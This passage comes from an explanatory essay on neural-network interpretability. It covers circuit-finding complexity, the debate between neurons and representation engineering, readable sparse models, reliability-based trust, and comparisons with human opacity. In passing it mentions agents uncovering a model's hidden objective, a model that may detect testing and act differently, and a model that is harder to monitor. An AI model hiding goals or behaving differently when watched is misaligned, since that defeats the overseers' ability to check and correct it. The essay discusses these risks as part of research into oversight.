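They also found that some useful questions are easy to answer. One is how to find a circuit that is enough to produce the output and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. If a computer deletes a network's neurons one at a time, and the output is different once they are all gone, it must first change at some step. The neurons left just before that step are enough to produce the output, and the neuron deleted at that step is the one they can't do without. The search needs at most one run per neuron, although the resulting circuit may contain many neurons that contribute nothing. It is also easy to find the neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another, because a computer can check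 them one by one. This may be partly why researchers have labelled far more neurons than they have traced circuits.

All of these proofs are about the worst case, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge. They show that no fast method works on every network, but the networks on which a method fails could be ones that encode logic puzzles and that nobody would ever train. Engineers regularly use programs that solve large NP-hard problems, because the problems that arise in practice are often easier than the worst ones. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate several of their questions about single inputs into a form that such programs accept. People also rarely need the smallest circuit, and Nanda and colleagues learned a great deal about their addition network without finding it.

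Adolfi and colleagues doubt that trained networks are easy cases. Present methods for finding circuits often disagree with one another, and the circuits they find often don't reproduce the behaviour they should. These failures are some evidence that the problem is hard, but a poor method can also fail on an easy problem. If the conjectures about hard questions are true, the theorems rule out a fast method guaranteed to work for every network, but they don't show that a useful explanation of a particular network must take a lot of computation.

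### Whether mechanism is the right aim

Large networks may be opaque only because the tools are immature. Amodei hoped in 2025 for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and Cammarata thinks that reading neurons directly might be most of what interpretability needs. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in the AI Frontiers essay that trying to explain models by their neurons and circuits is a mistake. They would put fewer resources into it and plan on the assumption that it won't work.

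Their main reason is that large networks are complex systems, like the weather or the brain. A meteorologist doesn't follow individual molecules, and few psychologists try to explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. They also think past attempts to explain networks through their parts have had poor results. In 2021, for example, researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron in BERT, an earlier language model, and saw a convincing pattern. When they tried a different collection of text, quite different sentences activated the same neuron most strongly. In 2023 a team at DeepMind spent months identifying the neurons that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, used for one task. A slight change in the format of the task made those neurons less useful for explaining how the model did it.

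Instead, they recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correlate with a general property, such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken those patterns. They support working at this level by noting that models often keep much of their behaviour when someone removes whole layers, so a single component may reveal little on its own.

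The essay's judgment that returns have been "roughly nonexistent" now looks too harsh. Since it appeared, researchers have used written descriptions of a model's activations to find faulty translations in Claude's training data, and AI agents have used such descriptions to uncover a hidden objective. Those methods don't trace individual neurons, though, so Hendrycks and Hiscott could fairly count them as support for working at a higher level. The dispute is then about which parts of a model to study, and both sides agree that people should look inside.

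Meteorologists can ignore molecules because physicists worked out that weather depends mostly on quantities such as temperature, pressure and humidity, and found the equations that connect them. Nobody has yet found equivalent quantities and equations for language models, so the comparison with weather is incomplete. A researcher who strengthens an "honesty" pattern and gets more honest answers has learned that the pattern affects honesty, but she doesn't know what else it affects or when it will stop working.

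Even good tools may not make models understandable if the models change faster than researchers can study them. The computer scientists Horvitz and West warned in 2026 that understanding is falling behind, and some evidence supports them. GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, and larger Gemma 3 models use more neurons for each token than smaller ones. Developers also released several generations of models while specialists were still arguing about how a one-layer network adds.

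The main reason for optimism is that much of the work no longer depends on people's time. In work by Tigges and colleagues, AI agents wrote and tested descriptions of neurons, so a company could explain a bigger model by running more agents. But the agents are opaque too, so researchers can't take their descriptions on trust and need tests that a wrong description would fail, such as predicting the effect of switching the neuron off.

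### Models built to be readable

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, helped find the short rule that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS on the Florida data. In 2019 she argued that where the stakes are high, as in courts, hospitals and lending, people should use models they can read instead of opaque models with explanations attached. An explanation that always agreed with a model would be the same as the model, she argued, so a simpler one must sometimes be wrong. If it agrees with the model nine times in ten, it is wrong about one applicant in ten, and applicants can't tell whether the explanation they got is wrong.

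Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table. The Florida results support her. A bank or a court that chooses an opaque model for decisions of this kind ought to show what it gains.

Her case is much weaker for language and images, where the input consists of tokens or pixels that have no useful meaning on their own. Nobody has written a points table that can translate text. Size is also a problem, because a person can understand each branch of a decision tree with a million branches without understanding the whole tree. Bryon Aragam, quoted in *Can We Break Open AI’s Black Box?*, is more hopeful. He says that people can build a network as big and deep as they like and "still have interpretability baked in from the beginning".

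OpenAI tested a version of that idea in November 2025 with weight-sparse transformers. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every neuron connects to thousands of others. OpenAI's researchers forced most of the weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For several simple tasks, they then removed everything the model didn't need and examined what was left. The remaining circuits were about sixteen times smaller than those from normal models with similar performance on ordinary text.

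In one task, the model had to finish a piece of text in the programming language Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works like this:

1. One neuron detects that a token is a quotation mark of either kind.
2. Another neuron's activation depends on whether the mark is single or double.
3. An attention component uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.
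4. The model outputs a mark of that type.

A programmer could have written this procedure, and she can check it by removing one of the connections.

OpenAI estimated that its readable, sparse models needed between 100 and 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. The researchers also hadn't managed to keep the models readable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero parameters. Kimi K3 uses thousands of times as many for each token. No company would spend that much on computing for a commercial chatbot. But a readable model could still help researchers understand an ordinary one, and they reported early attempts to connect the two. The result is also evidence that a language model doesn't have to be tangled to work, though it is little evidence about whether a very capable one does.

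### Trust without explanation

Another way to deal with opacity is to accept it and ask only whether the model is reliable. The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended this view for computer simulations in 2018, and Durán, who calls it computational reliabilism, later applied it to AI. As Doboszewski and Elder explain it, people are justified in believing the results of a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if they don't know how it works. Scientists have long treated instruments such as microscopes in much the same way.

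Doboszewski and Elder apply this to pictures of black holes. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio dishes around the world, which together sample only part of the incoming signal, so many different images would fit the data. Algorithms choose among them using assumptions about what an image should look like. This work is slow. Astronomers published an image in 2024 from data they had collected in 2018, and planned extensions of the telescope will collect far more. Machine learning could speed this up, and Doboszewski and Elder would allow it even if nobody could explain the network, but only where other methods independently check the result. They worry more about the simulations that some of these networks would depend on, because simulations of Sagittarius A* are opaque too.

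The condition about independent checks matters most here. Astronomers can check their images by processing the same data with several algorithms and comparing the results. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unusual legal problem to avoid paying a lawyer may still need a lawyer to check the advice.

Testing can also miss rare failures. If a model passes all of 3,000 tests, a statistician can be 95 percent confident only that it fails less than about once in 1,000 cases. At a million requests a day, that could still mean up to a thousand failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real requests and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Both assumptions are reasonable for a telescope's software but doubtful for a language model, because people can ask it anything and it may detect when someone is testing it.

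Showing that a model is reliable also doesn't satisfy everyone who asks for an explanation. A bank might show that its model is right for 95 percent of borrowers, but a rejected applicant wants to know whether he is among the other 5 percent, which he can't learn from an average.

### Opaque people

Defenders of opaque models often point out that people are opaque too. Søgaard imagines a doctor, Mary, who by coincidence has only seen sleep apnoea in patients with bushy eyebrows. Eric, who has bushy eyebrows, comes to her with breathing problems at night, and she diagnoses sleep apnoea. He suspects that his eyebrows influenced her. Nobody can find out, because Mary may not know herself, and no brain scanner can read the reasons for a diagnosis. She may also have forgotten the patients who shaped her judgment.

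A computer can print every step of a network's calculation, and a developer who keeps the records can rerun its training. Søgaard concludes that neural networks are less opaque than people in practice. In their AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott use the same comparison to argue that, since people can't fully explain their own decisions, we probably shouldn't expect step-by-step accounts of equally complex models. They quote Michael Polanyi's remark that "we know more than we can tell" and give the example of a driver, who often can't say why she chose one parking space over the next.

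The comparison is a fair answer to the claim that opacity alone disqualifies a system from making decisions, since that standard would also disqualify doctors. But patients have reasons to trust doctors besides the explanations they give. Patients know roughly what mistakes people make, because they make similar ones, and a medical board can take away a doctor's licence. A network can fail in ways that no person would, and if thousands of hospitals use the same network, the same mistake can occur in all of them at once. Søgaard accepts that people may be preferable for reasons other than transparency, such as their legal status.

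His example also supports asking more of machines than of people. A hospital can show a network the same patient thousands of times with thinner eyebrows, then search its activations for what changed. It can't test Mary this way, because she would remember the first visit. But that is a poor reason not to test the network if the check takes little effort and a biased diagnosis could harm someone.
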